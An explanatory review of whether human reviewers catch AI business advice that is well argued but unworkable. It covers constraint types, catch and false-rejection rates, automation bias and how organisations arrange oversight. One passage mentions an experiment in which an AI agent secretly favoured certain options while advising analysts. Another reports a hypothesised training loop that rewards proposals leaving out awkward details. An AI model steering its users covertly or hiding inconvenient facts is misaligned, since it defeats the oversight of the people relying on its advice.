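# Can human experts catch AI business recommendations that are sound in theory but impractical?

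## What counts as an impractical recommendation, and what it means to catch one

Organisations use AI systems for business advice, such as where to spend a marketing budget, which supplier to choose or how to staff a warehouse. Often a person, known as a human in the loop, must approve, change or reject the advice before anyone acts on it. That person is often a subject-matter expert, someone with professional knowledge of the field or organisation concerned. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift in such experts' work from performing tasks to overseeing AI output. Whether this oversight protects an organisation depends partly on whether the reviewer catches advice that is well argued but cannot work in that organisation.

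Suppose a retailer has 150,000 dollars to spend on marketing this year. Its managers ask an AI system how to bring customers back more often, and the system recommends a loyalty programme. The argument is sound, because repeat customers spend more, the retailer could use its sales records to decide whom to reward, and rival chains have gained from similar schemes. But the recommendation is impractical, because the programme costs 400,000 dollars, which is more than the retailer's whole marketing budget.

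An impractical recommendation is advice whose reasoning holds in general but which the organisation receiving it cannot carry out, or could carry out only at a loss. Constraints are the limits a plan must respect, and they include budget, staff, time, the law and existing contracts.

Research on idea generation gives some reason to treat practicality as a separate quality. In *Identifying Quality, Novel, and Creative Ideas*, Dean, Hender and colleagues (2006) examined 90 studies and built scales that score an idea separately for novelty, workability, relevance and specificity. The four scores were statistically distinct, and raters agreed closely. This agreement shows that people can share a notion of workability, but not that the ideas they rated as workable would have worked.

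In 1980, the strategy scholar Richard Rumelt made feasibility one of four tests of a business strategy. According to a summary by Mind Tools, a management training publisher, a feasible strategy neither overtaxes available resources nor creates unsolvable sub-problems. Rumelt also held that testing can reveal a strategy's critical flaws but can never show that it will work. A reviewer's approval therefore means only that the reviewer found no flaw.

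### Three kinds of fault

The loyalty programme breaks a stated constraint if the brief given to the AI system included the 150,000-dollar limit. A reviewer needs the brief and the plan's full cost to notice this, and comparing them takes a few minutes. Finding the full cost can take some work, since a proposal may include the software licence but leave out the discounts and staff training.

Now suppose a smaller version costs 120,000 dollars. It fits the budget, but the retailer's contract with its till supplier forbids connecting outside software until next year, and nobody told the AI system about the contract. The plan breaks an unstated constraint. To catch this, the reviewer needs private information, which means relevant facts that the expert knows and the AI system never received, and has to remember the contract when nothing in the document brings it to mind. A consultant with twenty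 years in retail may well miss the problem, while the junior buyer who signed the till contract sees it at once. Both count as experts, but only knowledge like the buyer's helps with this fault.

In a third version, there is no such contract and the plan fits every known constraint, but it fails in execution. After the retailer launches it, cashiers skip the sign-up question when the queue is long, most of the people who join are regulars who would have paid full price anyway, and the discounts cost more than the extra sales bring in. The reviewer could not have learned this beforehand from any document or colleague, and would have needed to forecast it from experience of comparable programmes or from a small trial.

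*A Taxonomy of Constraints in Simulation-Based Optimization* (Le Digabel and Wild, 2015) draws similar distinctions in mathematical optimization, for problems where testing a candidate solution can mean running a computationally demanding simulation. Known constraints are stated in the problem's formulation, while hidden constraints are not and are typically discovered when the simulation crashes. The paper also separates constraints that can be checked before running the simulation from those that require a run. A cap on a sum of money is its example of the most common and easiest class, constraints that are known and can be checked in advance.

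Under their scheme, a limit's class depends on whether somebody wrote it down. "Hidden" means hidden from the solver. Whoever built the simulator may know the limit, as the retailer's buyer knows the till contract, and one more line in the brief would make that contract a stated constraint. Even a stated budget can require a run to check, if the simulation produces the spending. For example, if a software project is capped at 150,000 dollars but its cost emerges only during the build, nobody can verify at the time of review that it will stay under the cap.

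livinfo's *Strategy Evaluation* (2014), a text of Rumelt's essay on a blog, describes money as the easiest limit to quantify and normally the first one people test a strategy against. It describes the skills of people and the organisation as harder to quantify and more rigid. For example, a retailer can sometimes find another 50,000 dollars, but it cannot quickly find shop managers who have run a loyalty programme before.

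People may soon have little need to check whether an AI recommendation respects a single written limit. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) ran a current commercial model on workplace tasks while designing a test of how well people work with AI. The model followed a rule written in the materials in 10 out of 10 runs and detected a conflict between two figures just as often, but these are small counts from one model.

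Constraints are harder to handle when they accumulate. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 307 household tasks, each with about forty undisclosed constraints, such as having no iron for a creased suit. A model learned of a constraint only when its plan broke it. GPT-5 did best, finishing with an acceptable plan 67.75% of the time, and the models sometimes broke constraints they had already learned about. Newer models have since replaced these, and household tasks are very different from retail strategy. But the set-up resembles expert review in that someone who knows the constraint has to point it out, and in a business that person is usually the expert.

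Catching an impractical recommendation is different from catching a factual error. If the AI system wrote that a rival's programme began in 2019 when it began in 2022, anyone could look up the date, and two reviewers who did so would agree. A recommendation that breaks a stated constraint is almost as easy to check, because the constraint is in the brief. Checking facts can miss the other faults. An expert can verify every sentence of the 120,000-dollar proposal, find them all true and still approve a plan that the till contract forbids. Evidence about fact-checking is therefore a poor guide to whether experts can catch impractical recommendations. In the checking exercises that Peh and colleagues describe, candidates look for statements that a source does not support, and a person could excel at that without thinking of a contract that is missing from the materials.

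### What a reviewer needs besides knowledge

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when its outputs or context of use create risks. It names three preconditions for monitoring: the relevant information must be available to the reviewer, who must notice it and interpret it correctly. A reviewer who overlooks a budget line has failed to notice available information. The till contract may not be available to the reviewer if it sits in another department's files. For a plan that fails in execution, much of the relevant information does not yet exist at the time of review.

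Catching an impractical recommendation takes more than recognising the fault. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) set four conditions for an effective overseer, which Faas and colleagues summarise as the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over one's own conduct, and the motivation to do the job properly. A marketing analyst who sees the budget problem but has no authority to stop the launch does not meet the first condition.

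Several terms describe how a knowledgeable reviewer can still let a bad plan through. Deference is adopting the AI system's view, whether or not it is right. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking it oneself. Rubber-stamping is routine approval without a check that could have led to rejection. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) distinguishes a symbolic human role from effective oversight, which has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) likewise calls oversight effective when it reliably reduces the risks of using the system, but neither definition is quantitative.

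### Two rates

An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from the AI system's recommendation. Because an override can be a mistake, measuring how well reviewers perform takes two rates. The catch rate is the share of faulty recommendations that the reviewer rejects or corrects. The false rejection rate is the share of good recommendations that the reviewer wrongly rejects or changes.

Both come from signal detection theory, which studies how people tell a signal from noise, and where they are called the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. These terms can be confusing because papers define them differently. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which is about AI systems that check other AI systems, a hit is a faulty item that the overseer rejects. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit is correct advice that a person accepts, and a false alarm is wrong advice that they accept. A reviewer with a 60%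 catch rate has a hit rate of 60% under the first definition and, roughly, a false-alarm rate of 40% under the second.

*Beyond Accuracy* also records whether a rejection names the actual fault, and calls one that does a "right-reason hit". This distinction is useful for business advice because a manager who rejects the 400,000-dollar programme out of a general dislike of loyalty cards raises the catch rate, but will not object when the next proposal costs just as much.

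Suppose that the retailer's AI system makes 200 recommendations, of which 20 are impractical and 180 are good. An expert reviews them all.

| | Impractical | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 12 | 27 | 39 |
| Approved | 8 | 153 | 161 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The catch rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and the false rejection rate is 27 out of 180, or 15%. Only 8 of the 161 approved recommendations, about 5%, are faulty, which will please managers who look only at the approved ones. But that figure is low mostly because few recommendations were faulty to begin with. Without any review, it would have been 10%.

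Judged by accuracy, however, the expert looks worse than no review at all. The expert decided correctly 165 times out of 200, or 82.5%, while someone who approved everything unread would have been right 180 times, or 90%.

Accuracy can also hide large differences between reviewers. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that people with equal accuracy may require very different amounts of evidence before they decide. If one reviewer rejects 2 of the 20 impractical recommendations and 17 of the 180 good ones, and another rejects 18 and 33, each makes 35 mistakes and scores 82.5%. Yet the second reviewer catches 90% of the impractical recommendations, while the first catches 10%, barely more than if they had rejected the same number at random.

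The approval rate is no better a guide. The retailer's expert approved 80.5% of the recommendations, but rejecting 39 of them at random would give the same rate and catch about four faults.

### What each mistake costs

Approving everything is more accurate than expert review only because accuracy counts a missed fault and a wrong rejection as equally bad. The expert prevents 12 failures but rejects 27 good plans. Review is therefore worthwhile if a missed fault does more than 2.25 times (27/12) as much harm as a wrong rejection.

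In a hypothetical case, an impractical plan wastes 90,000 dollars before someone cancels it, and wrongly rejecting a workable plan forgoes 20,000 dollars of profit, so the ratio of the two losses is 4.5. The expert saves 1,080,000 dollars by catching 12 impractical plans and loses 540,000 by wrongly rejecting 27 workable ones. The 200 reviews, at 1,000 dollars each, cost another 200,000, which raises the break-even ratio from 2.25 to about 3.1.

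Medical statisticians use the same reasoning to judge diagnostic models. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* requires a model to beat two default policies, treating every patient and treating none. For the retailer, the equivalent policies are to reject everything and to approve everything. The table below counts the cost of a wrong rejection as one unit and leaves out the reviewer's time.

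| Policy | Decisions right | Cost if a miss costs 1 | Cost if a miss costs 5 | Cost if a miss costs 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 90% | 20 | 100 | 500 |
| Expert review | 82.5% | 35 | 67 | 227 |
| Reject everything | 10% | 180 | 180 | 180 |

Expert review is the cheapest of the three options when missing a fault costs between 2.25 and about 19 times as much as wrongly rejecting a recommendation. Above that range, the eight faults the experts miss cost so much that the retailer would do better to ignore the AI system altogether.

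The break-even point also depends on how many recommendations are impractical, so an expert's review can stop being worthwhile as the AI system improves, even if the expert is as accurate as before. If only 4 of the 200 recommendations were impractical, an expert with the same two rates would catch 2.4 of them on average and wrongly reject 29.4 good ones. The review would then be worthwhile only if a miss cost more than 12 times as much as a wrong rejection.

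Peh and colleagues give the standard formulas for sensitivity and for the best rejection threshold. Sensitivity, the ability to tell faulty recommendations from good ones, is the gap between the two rates after converting each to a position on the normal curve. It is about 1.3 for the retailer's expert, where zero means guessing. The best threshold depends on how common faults are and how much each kind of mistake costs. Under the model's assumptions, this expert's threshold would be ideal if a miss cost about 5.4 times as much as a wrong rejection. If misses cost more than that, the expert should reject more readily.

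A test that scores reviewers only on how many impractical recommendations they catch ignores all this and, as Peh and colleagues note, rewards them for being suspicious. *Beyond Accuracy* illustrates its terms with a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 58%. A reviewer with those rates would catch nearly all of the retailer's 20 impractical recommendations but also reject 104 good ones.

No formula gives the cost ratio, and experts disagree about it. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A common rule recommends advanced surgery when that chance is at least 10%, which means accepting up to 9 unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds ranging from 5%, which accepts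 up to 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one, to 40%, which accepts up to 1.5. Businesses seldom write down any such figure for a failed marketing plan.

The retailer therefore has to know the catch rate, the false rejection rate and the relative harm of the two mistakes before calling the expert's review reliable. Splitting the catch rate by kind of fault would also help. If all 12 catches were plans over the stated budget, which could have been flagged with a spreadsheet, and all 8 misses involved contracts or execution, the 60% catch rate would overstate the expert's skill.

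The retailer cannot get these figures from its ordinary records. Nobody carries out a rejected plan, so the retailer never learns which 27 of its 39 rejections were mistakes. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, by Langer, Lazar and Baum, describes regulators as choosing between simple checklists that may be ineffective and empirical tests that take considerable resources. The retailer could run an empirical test by mixing recommendations already known to be good or bad into those the expert normally reviews.

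## Four views of what expert review can do

Writers disagree about what happens when an expert reviews a well-argued but impractical recommendation. Some expect the expert to catch it, because the expert knows the organisation and the AI system does not. Others expect the expert to go along with it. A third group expects experts to intervene often but reject plans that would have worked. A fourth thinks the result depends mostly on how the organisation sets up the review. The positions overlap, and some writers supply arguments for more than one. Much of the reasoning is older than today's AI systems and comes from psychologists who compared clinicians with formulas, research on industrial control rooms, and management scientists who wondered why managers ignored their models.

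### Experts know things that no model was given

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared trained clinicians' judgement with statistical formulas as ways of predicting what people will do. He mostly favoured the formulas, but described a case in which nobody should follow one. Suppose a formula uses facts such as a professor's age and habits to give a 90% chance that the professor will go to the cinema tonight, but a friend knows that the professor broke a leg this morning. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, so the friend should ignore it.

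The encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl* gives two reasons why the broken-leg example works. The broken leg is an objective fact that an observer can determine very accurately, and it correlates strongly with staying at home. The friend doesn't need to understand statistics or find a flaw in the formula.

The retailer's till contract has both features. The buyer who signed it can produce it, and the contract rules out the 120,000-dollar loyalty programme however good the argument for the programme is. It matters little whether the buyer or the AI system reasons better, because even a very capable model will still recommend the programme if it has no information about the contract.

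Managers received technically correct but unusable advice long before language models existed. Operations research applies mathematical models to business decisions such as stock levels and advertising budgets. In *Models and Managers* (1970), John Little, a management scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, complained that managers practically never used such models. He put much of the blame on the models, which often left out important factors. He warned that such omissions are especially dangerous when a model searches for the best possible plan, because a plan can come out best because the model omits its flaws. For example, a model that includes the effect of advertising on sales but not the warehouse's shipping capacity may recommend a campaign that sells more goods than the retailer can deliver.

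Little also thought it reasonable for managers to prefer a simple analysis they understood, since they had to answer for the result. He proposed building models simple enough for managers to control, and asking managers for some of the inputs, such as what would happen to sales if advertising stopped. This approach uses the expert's knowledge to make the recommendation rather than to veto it afterwards.

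Russell Ackoff, one of the founders of operations research in the United States, went further in *The Future of Operational Research Is Past* (1979). He argued that managers do not face separate problems but "messes", systems of problems that change and affect one another. An analyst extracts one problem from the mess, models it and solves the model. The solution is the best one for the model, but the model never represents the situation perfectly, and solving one part well can make the whole worse. The loyalty programme, for instance, addresses the problem of bringing customers back. The retailer's managers also have to replace the tills, cope with a shortage of experienced shop managers and fight a price war with a rival, all at the same time.

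Both complaints are about technically sound advice, so they are a close historical parallel to impractical AI recommendations. They do not show that managers were right every time they ignored a model, because some of the unused advice may have been good.

Ningyuan Chen, a management researcher at the University of Toronto, makes a modern version of the argument in the Rotman Insights Hub's *'Don't fire the humans.' Why people are still needed through AI's boom*. Many petrol-station chains use AI to set prices, and station managers often know things about the local market that are hard to build into the software. Without live data on competitors, the software sets prices too high, as though the station were a monopoly. Chen suggests charging the AI system's price or the local average, whichever is lower. Under another of his rules, a manager who believes the price should rise by between 3%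 and 7% uses those figures as limits, so a recommended rise of 10% becomes 7%. The manager contributes one piece of local knowledge and leaves the rest of the calculation to the software. This approach works better for prices, which a manager can adjust by degrees, than for a programme that a contract forbids outright.

One objection is that an expert who knows the decisive fact may still defer to a confident recommendation. Those who stress local knowledge can reply that the buyer doesn't need to out-argue the AI system. The buyer can check whether the till contract allows a loyalty programme just by looking, whereas judging whether the programme is a good idea means weighing reasons, which the AI system is good at supplying. They can add that writing every fact into the brief is unrealistic, because the buyer may think of the contract only on seeing a plan that would breach it.

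### Experts go along with the machine

However, the buyer will look only if approving AI plans has not become a habit. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating industrial processes can make the people who supervise them less able to do so. Designers regard operators as unreliable and automate whatever they can, which leaves operators with an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks, along with monitoring the system and taking over when it fails. But people find it hard to stay alert while watching a system that rarely goes wrong, and the skills needed to take over fade without practice. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) quotes Bainbridge's point that removing the easy parts of a task can make the difficult parts harder.

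She also pointed out that the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned by running the process by hand, and that their successors would not have this experience. The same could happen at the retailer. Its marketing manager spent years estimating campaign costs and knows that discounts usually cost more than the software. A successor who has only ever approved AI-written plans may not think to ask about discounts.

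Bainbridge also argued that if an organisation installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good basis for judging those decisions. Ben Green applies this to public policy in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021). He surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight and argued that they rest on the unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He argues that evaluating the quality of a prediction is harder than making one. This argument is most convincing when the expert and the machine use the same information to answer the same question, such as how many customers will come back. It is less convincing when the buyer knows about a contract that is missing from the machine's data.

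Green also argues that people cannot reliably add what an algorithm leaves out, because they give more weight to the factors it emphasises. Officials often defend human overrides by saying that people can do this. The loyalty proposal discusses repeat purchases, reward levels and rival schemes at length, so the marketing manager finishes it thinking about reward levels, and nothing in it prompts any thought about tills. Green concludes that if an algorithm ignores something essential, its owners should change it to include the missing factor or stop using it.

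In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price call a similar mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they respond to an algorithm's shortcomings by adding a human to the process. This is a mistake because putting a person and a machine together does not automatically combine their complementary strengths.

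Green thinks an ineffective reviewer can be worse than none. The promise of human review gives officials a false sense of security, so they adopt tools they would otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, front-line staff who had little control over the system take the blame. Similarly, the retailer's board might buy a planning tool it does not trust because the marketing manager will check the output, and later blame the manager if the programme fails.

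The concern has grown with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person using an agent must pursue their own goal while policing the agent's actions. The agent repeatedly requests permission to continue, and the person eventually stops reading the requests closely. The person also does less of the underlying work and so gets worse at judging it.

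Mitchell and her co-authors also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on whether users approve of the output. If tired reviewers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training will favour such summaries, and the next review will be even weaker. In business advice, this loop would reward proposals that leave out awkward details. The authors infer this risk from how developers train such systems and have not measured it.

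Thomas Smith, a law professor whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026), considers a machine whose advice is reliably better than the decision-maker's own. Following that advice is often the rational choice each time, even for someone diligent and careful, but doing so over a whole career may erode the judgement that meaningful human control requires.

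Mitchell and colleagues dispute the common view that better tools and better-organised reviews will solve the problem. They argue that explanations and detailed logs help only reviewers who have the attention and judgement to use them, and that prolonged use of agents wears down both. They also reject the idea that people will simply adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent needs a person to authorise actions in the middle of a plan. Green accepts that design and training could bring some improvement, but argues that training cannot eliminate automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues are less pessimistic than their slogan suggests. They object to the way organisations currently run oversight, and recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI.

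### Experts intervene, but in the wrong cases

Meehl's work suggests that if experts deferred less and objected more often, they could make things worse. His 1954 book reviewed the few existing comparisons between clinicians and formulas, and the formulas generally did at least as well. In a 1996 preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that later studies had overwhelmingly come out the same way.

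Robyn Dawes, a psychologist who worked with Meehl, helped explain why. A formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, while a clinician's answer can change with tiredness or a memorable recent patient. A statistical formula also weights each fact by how well it has predicted past outcomes, whereas clinicians weight facts by impression and often never learn how their predictions turned out. Dawes thought people were good at choosing which facts matter but poor at combining them. By that reasoning, the retailer's marketing manager is well placed to say that staffing matters to a loyalty programme, but less well placed to judge how much a staff shortage would cut its returns.

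A common objection is that statistics about a group cannot settle an individual case. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home does not necessarily have an 80% chance of reoffending. Managers make much the same argument when they say their company is different. Meehl replied that someone who must play Russian roulette only once will still choose the revolver with one live round over the one with five.

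Meehl's followers accept the broken-leg example but think such cases are rare. According to *Paul Meehl*, Meehl argued that mental health professionals seldom have information as clear as a broken leg, and so can seldom justify setting aside a valid statistical prediction. In 1989 Dawes, David Faust and Meehl wrote that clinicians who are free to override a formula seem to find too many exceptions. A manager who feels sure that "our customers don't like cards" may trust this hunch as much as the till contract.

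A fact justifies an exception only if it is strong enough to make staying at home the better guess. A 90% chance that the professor goes to the cinema means odds of nine to one, so the fact must be more than nine times as common on evenings when the professor stays in as on evenings when the professor goes out. A broken leg easily passes this test. If looking tired at lunch is twice as common before an evening at home, it only reduces the odds to 4.5 to one, and the cinema is still the better guess.

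The retailer's AI system also makes nine good recommendations for every impractical one. A rejection is therefore more likely to be right than wrong only if the reviewer is more than nine times as likely to doubt an impractical plan as a good one. The expert in the earlier example is only four times as likely.

A weaker doubt can justify a rejection when missing a fault costs more than wrongly rejecting a plan. If it costs 4.5 times as much, as in the earlier example, a doubt needs to be only twice as common with impractical plans as with practical ones (9 divided by 4.5), and the expert's doubts meet that threshold. But the threshold rises as impractical plans become rarer, so Meehl's warning becomes more important as AI advice improves, unless experts' doubts also become more accurate.

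In *Humans Out of the Loop*, the abstract of a talk, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2026) argues that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so follow AI advice least when it would help them most. Himmelreich concludes that people who recognise this weakness in themselves should commit in advance to following the AI system, much as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast.

Applied strictly, such a commitment would force the retailer to launch the loyalty programme even after the buyer remembered the contract. A sensible version would allow exceptions for such facts, and someone would have to decide beforehand which facts qualify. For example, a rule might let reviewers reject a recommendation only when they can point to a document or a figure. The buyer could then stop the programme by citing the contract, but the manager with a hunch about cards could not.

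People who stress local knowledge have a good answer to Meehl's argument. His formulas had a track record on the questions they were used to answer, whereas an AI system that recommends a new strategy to one retailer usually has none. Reading a contract also doesn't involve forecasting. His argument applies more strongly to plans that fail in execution, because judging them requires predicting behaviour. An experienced manager who predicts whether cashiers will skip the sign-up question when the queue is long may be more confident than accurate.

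### It depends on how the organisation arranges review

Nicolai Foss, a Danish management scholar, looks at the organisation around the expert, while the arguments so far treat the expert as someone alone with a recommendation. His essay *The Illusion of "a Human in the Loop"?*, published in November 2026, responds to an experiment in which professional analysts worked with an AI agent that secretly favoured certain options. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the experiment. According to Heil's *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion* (2026), Foss's essay argues that oversight needs three things.

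The reviewer needs expertise, which for Foss means knowing what would make a recommendation questionable. The reviewer also needs independent judgement, which means considering alternatives instead of accepting the AI system's framing. Someone who adopts the system's assumptions before looking at the evidence may provide little independent scrutiny, even if they review conscientiously. The reviewer also needs effective authority, which includes enough time, access to information and freedom from pressures that make approval almost automatic.

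The retailer could fail all of these conditions even with capable staff. The buyer knows about the till contract but is not one of the reviewers. The marketing manager is, but reads the AI system's proposal first and then checks its figures, without asking whether a loyalty programme was the right kind of plan. The director who signs it off has already promised the board a spring launch. Foss's conditions resemble those of Sterz and colleagues, but he puts more emphasis on escaping the AI system's framing. In Heil's example from a workshop on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, users checked that an answer had sources but not whether the sources were up to date.

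Foss uses a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole to explain how a person can approve a decision without really making it. Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority is effective control over the decision. In their 1997 model, a manager and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. If the manager succeeds, the manager chooses. If only the subordinate succeeds, the manager approves the subordinate's proposal, which is reasonable as long as their interests are similar enough. The manager therefore has real authority in a share *E* of cases and the subordinate in a share (1 − *E*) × *e*, where *E* and *e* are their respective probabilities of success.

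Suppose the retailer's director independently investigates 20% of the AI system's recommendations and approves the rest on trust. The AI system always has a proposal ready, so *e* is 1. The director has formal authority over every decision but real authority over only a fifth. If the director picks which recommendations to investigate at random, the expected share of impractical ones caught is at most 20%, however expert the director is. To catch more, the director must investigate more recommendations or become good at guessing which ones need it.

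Foss warns that AI agents are not subordinates with incentives in the usual sense. In Aghion and Tirole's model, one reason to trust subordinates is that closer checking discourages them from gathering information, since the manager will often overrule them. That reason is weaker for an AI system, which need not lose motivation when the retailer checks its proposals more closely.

Other writers think the problem lies in everyday working arrangements. Tony Bader, a technology executive, writes in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) that when an AI system has ranked the options, summarised the evidence and set the default, much of the decision has been made before anyone clicks "approve". He adds that oversight becomes a formality if managers must defend every departure from a recommendation. Smith also worries about institutions that demand reasons only from people who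 disagree with the machine. At such a company, the marketing manager can approve the loyalty programme with one click but has to write a memo, and perhaps argue with the director, to reject it.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, note that a company can keep human review in name while its reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, similarly asks that reviewers have both real permission and the practical power to act on their own judgement in the time available. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships among people than on the link between one person and one machine. At the retailer, oversight may depend a good deal on whether the marketing manager knows the buyer well enough to ring and ask about the tills.

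Adding reviewers may not help if they all rely on the same AI system. Foss imagines three departments that recommend the same investment after consulting the same system. Their agreement looks like three separate judgements but may reflect one set of assumptions. If the finance, marketing and operations teams at the retailer all ask one AI system about the loyalty programme, and nobody has told it about the till contract, approval from all three provides no more protection than approval from one.

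Those who expect experts to defer would say that no arrangement can keep reviewers sharp when the AI system is nearly always right. Foss takes the risk of fading skills seriously, and asks how junior analysts will learn to compare approaches if they routinely accept the system's choice. But he thinks the answer depends on how the organisation divides the work. Reviewers may defer to a single persuasive recommendation, but they may practise their judgement if the system gives them several competing approaches and states the assumptions behind each. Bainbridge gives him some support, because she traced operators' difficulties to a design approach in which engineers automate what they can and give little thought to supporting the person who does the rest.

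A weakness of the organisational view is that its holders can explain away almost any result. If reviewers miss a fault, the view's holders can say the reviewers lacked time or independence. To make the claim testable, they would have to say beforehand which arrangements should work and how much these should raise the catch rate. Good arrangements also cost money and can take time. If the retailer commissions a competing plan for every AI recommendation, it may lose much of the time the AI system was supposed to save.

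### What would settle the disagreement

Part of the dispute is about what kind of error AI systems make. If most impractical recommendations break unwritten limits, a colleague who knows the missing fact is hard to replace. If most break written limits, other software may be able to catch them. If most fail in execution, reviewers have to make forecasts, the task on which Meehl and Dawes trusted experts least.

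The views also imply different catch rates. If local knowledge matters most, catch rates should be high among reviewers who have the relevant private information and low among the rest. If deference is the main problem, even reviewers who know about the contract should often miss the conflict, and more often after a long run of good advice. If organisation matters most, the same expert should catch more in one department than in another.

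Experts can catch most impractical recommendations only if the faults are visible at the time of review. If no one can tell in advance whether a plan is feasible, giving the expert more time or authority will not help, and the retailer would learn more from trying the loyalty programme in two shops.

Overriding a bad plan may not help, because its replacement could be worse. The marketing manager might correctly reject the loyalty programme but replace it with a leaflet campaign that loses even more money. Meehl's followers would also want to count the good plans the manager rejected.

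Finally, expert review depends on whether organisations let people say no. A buyer who notices the contract but keeps quiet because the director has already announced the launch leaves the same record as a buyer who never noticed it. More training might help a buyer who missed the contract, but one who kept quiet needs permission to object.

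## How AI business advice comes to ignore budgets and context

A reviewer has to look for different faults depending on how the recommendation went wrong. The retailer's AI system may propose an unworkable loyalty programme because nobody mentioned the till contract and the system did not prompt the user for such details. It may have received the budget but given it too little weight. It may also favour loyalty programmes because management writing praises them. Researchers have tested all three possibilities, mostly with puzzles, simulations and invented companies, so their results are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does in a real business.

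### Missing facts and unasked questions

People leave facts out of a request partly because they forget that the other party doesn't already know those facts, which economists call the curse of knowledge. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, examined 5,000 real requests to a commercial AI assistant and found that more than half lacked critical information. In one of their examples, a user asks for a laptop recommendation without giving a budget or a purpose.

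An assistant could make up for this by asking questions. To see how often models do, the researchers took 250 complete requests and removed information in two steps. They first made the goal vague but kept the details, so that "summarize this article" became "work on this article". Then they also removed details, which is closer to leaving out a budget. GPT-5.4 asked a question before answering on 10.8% of these vaguest requests, compared with 8.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rest of the time, the models answered immediately and filled the gaps with assumptions. Newer models have since replaced all three, but among the seven models tested, larger ones did not consistently ask more often than smaller ones.

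Zhang and colleagues suspect that training discourages questions by rewarding direct answers. They compared two remedies on an open model, Qwen3.5-27B. They either instructed the model to ask about missing information or trained it further, rewarding each question for the information it recovered and for how much it improved the final answer. The table shows the share of requests on which the model asked a question before answering.

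| Version of the model | Goal unclear | Goal and details missing | Nothing missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Instructed to ask | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Retrained | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

The instruction made the model ask questions more often, but about as often when nothing was missing as when something was. The retrained model could distinguish the two cases, so developers can probably change the behavior behind the low rates in the first row.

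Asking questions worked unusually well in the test, though, because a simulated user knew every missing fact and answered any relevant question. The retailer's marketing manager does not know about the till contract, so if the AI system asked whether the tills could support a loyalty programme, the manager might well say yes. Asking about the budget is also obvious, since nearly every plan has one, but few people would think to ask whether a supplier forbids outside software.

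*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models became less likely to ask for clarification when given retrieved documents, whether or not the question was ambiguous. The same models could often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it. A retailer that uploads its sales reports to an AI system may therefore get fewer questions about the contracts it forgot to upload.

Even when a fact is in the files, an AI agent may not look for it. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated tasks, each a simple request with an unstated requirement that the agent could discover by exploring its surroundings. The best model passed 48.3% of them. The requirements included privacy and accessibility as well as practical limits, so the result does not measure how often AI business plans fail.

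### Constraints that carry too little weight

Language models can miss a constraint even when they don't need to look anything up to recognise it. If someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, most models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers have measured this kind of failure badly, because a model can get many such questions right by favouring the cautious option without considering the constraint.

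They therefore wrote pairs of questions that differed only in whether the constraint applied, and checked whether the answer changed. By this measure, all ten models did worse than their ordinary accuracy suggested. They missed some constraints and applied others that were not there. The retailer's managers could run the same test by submitting two briefs that are identical except for the budget, which would be 150,000 dollars in one and 500,000 in the other. If an AI system recommends a cheap leaflet campaign both times, its advice fits the smaller budget, but it may not have taken the budget into account.

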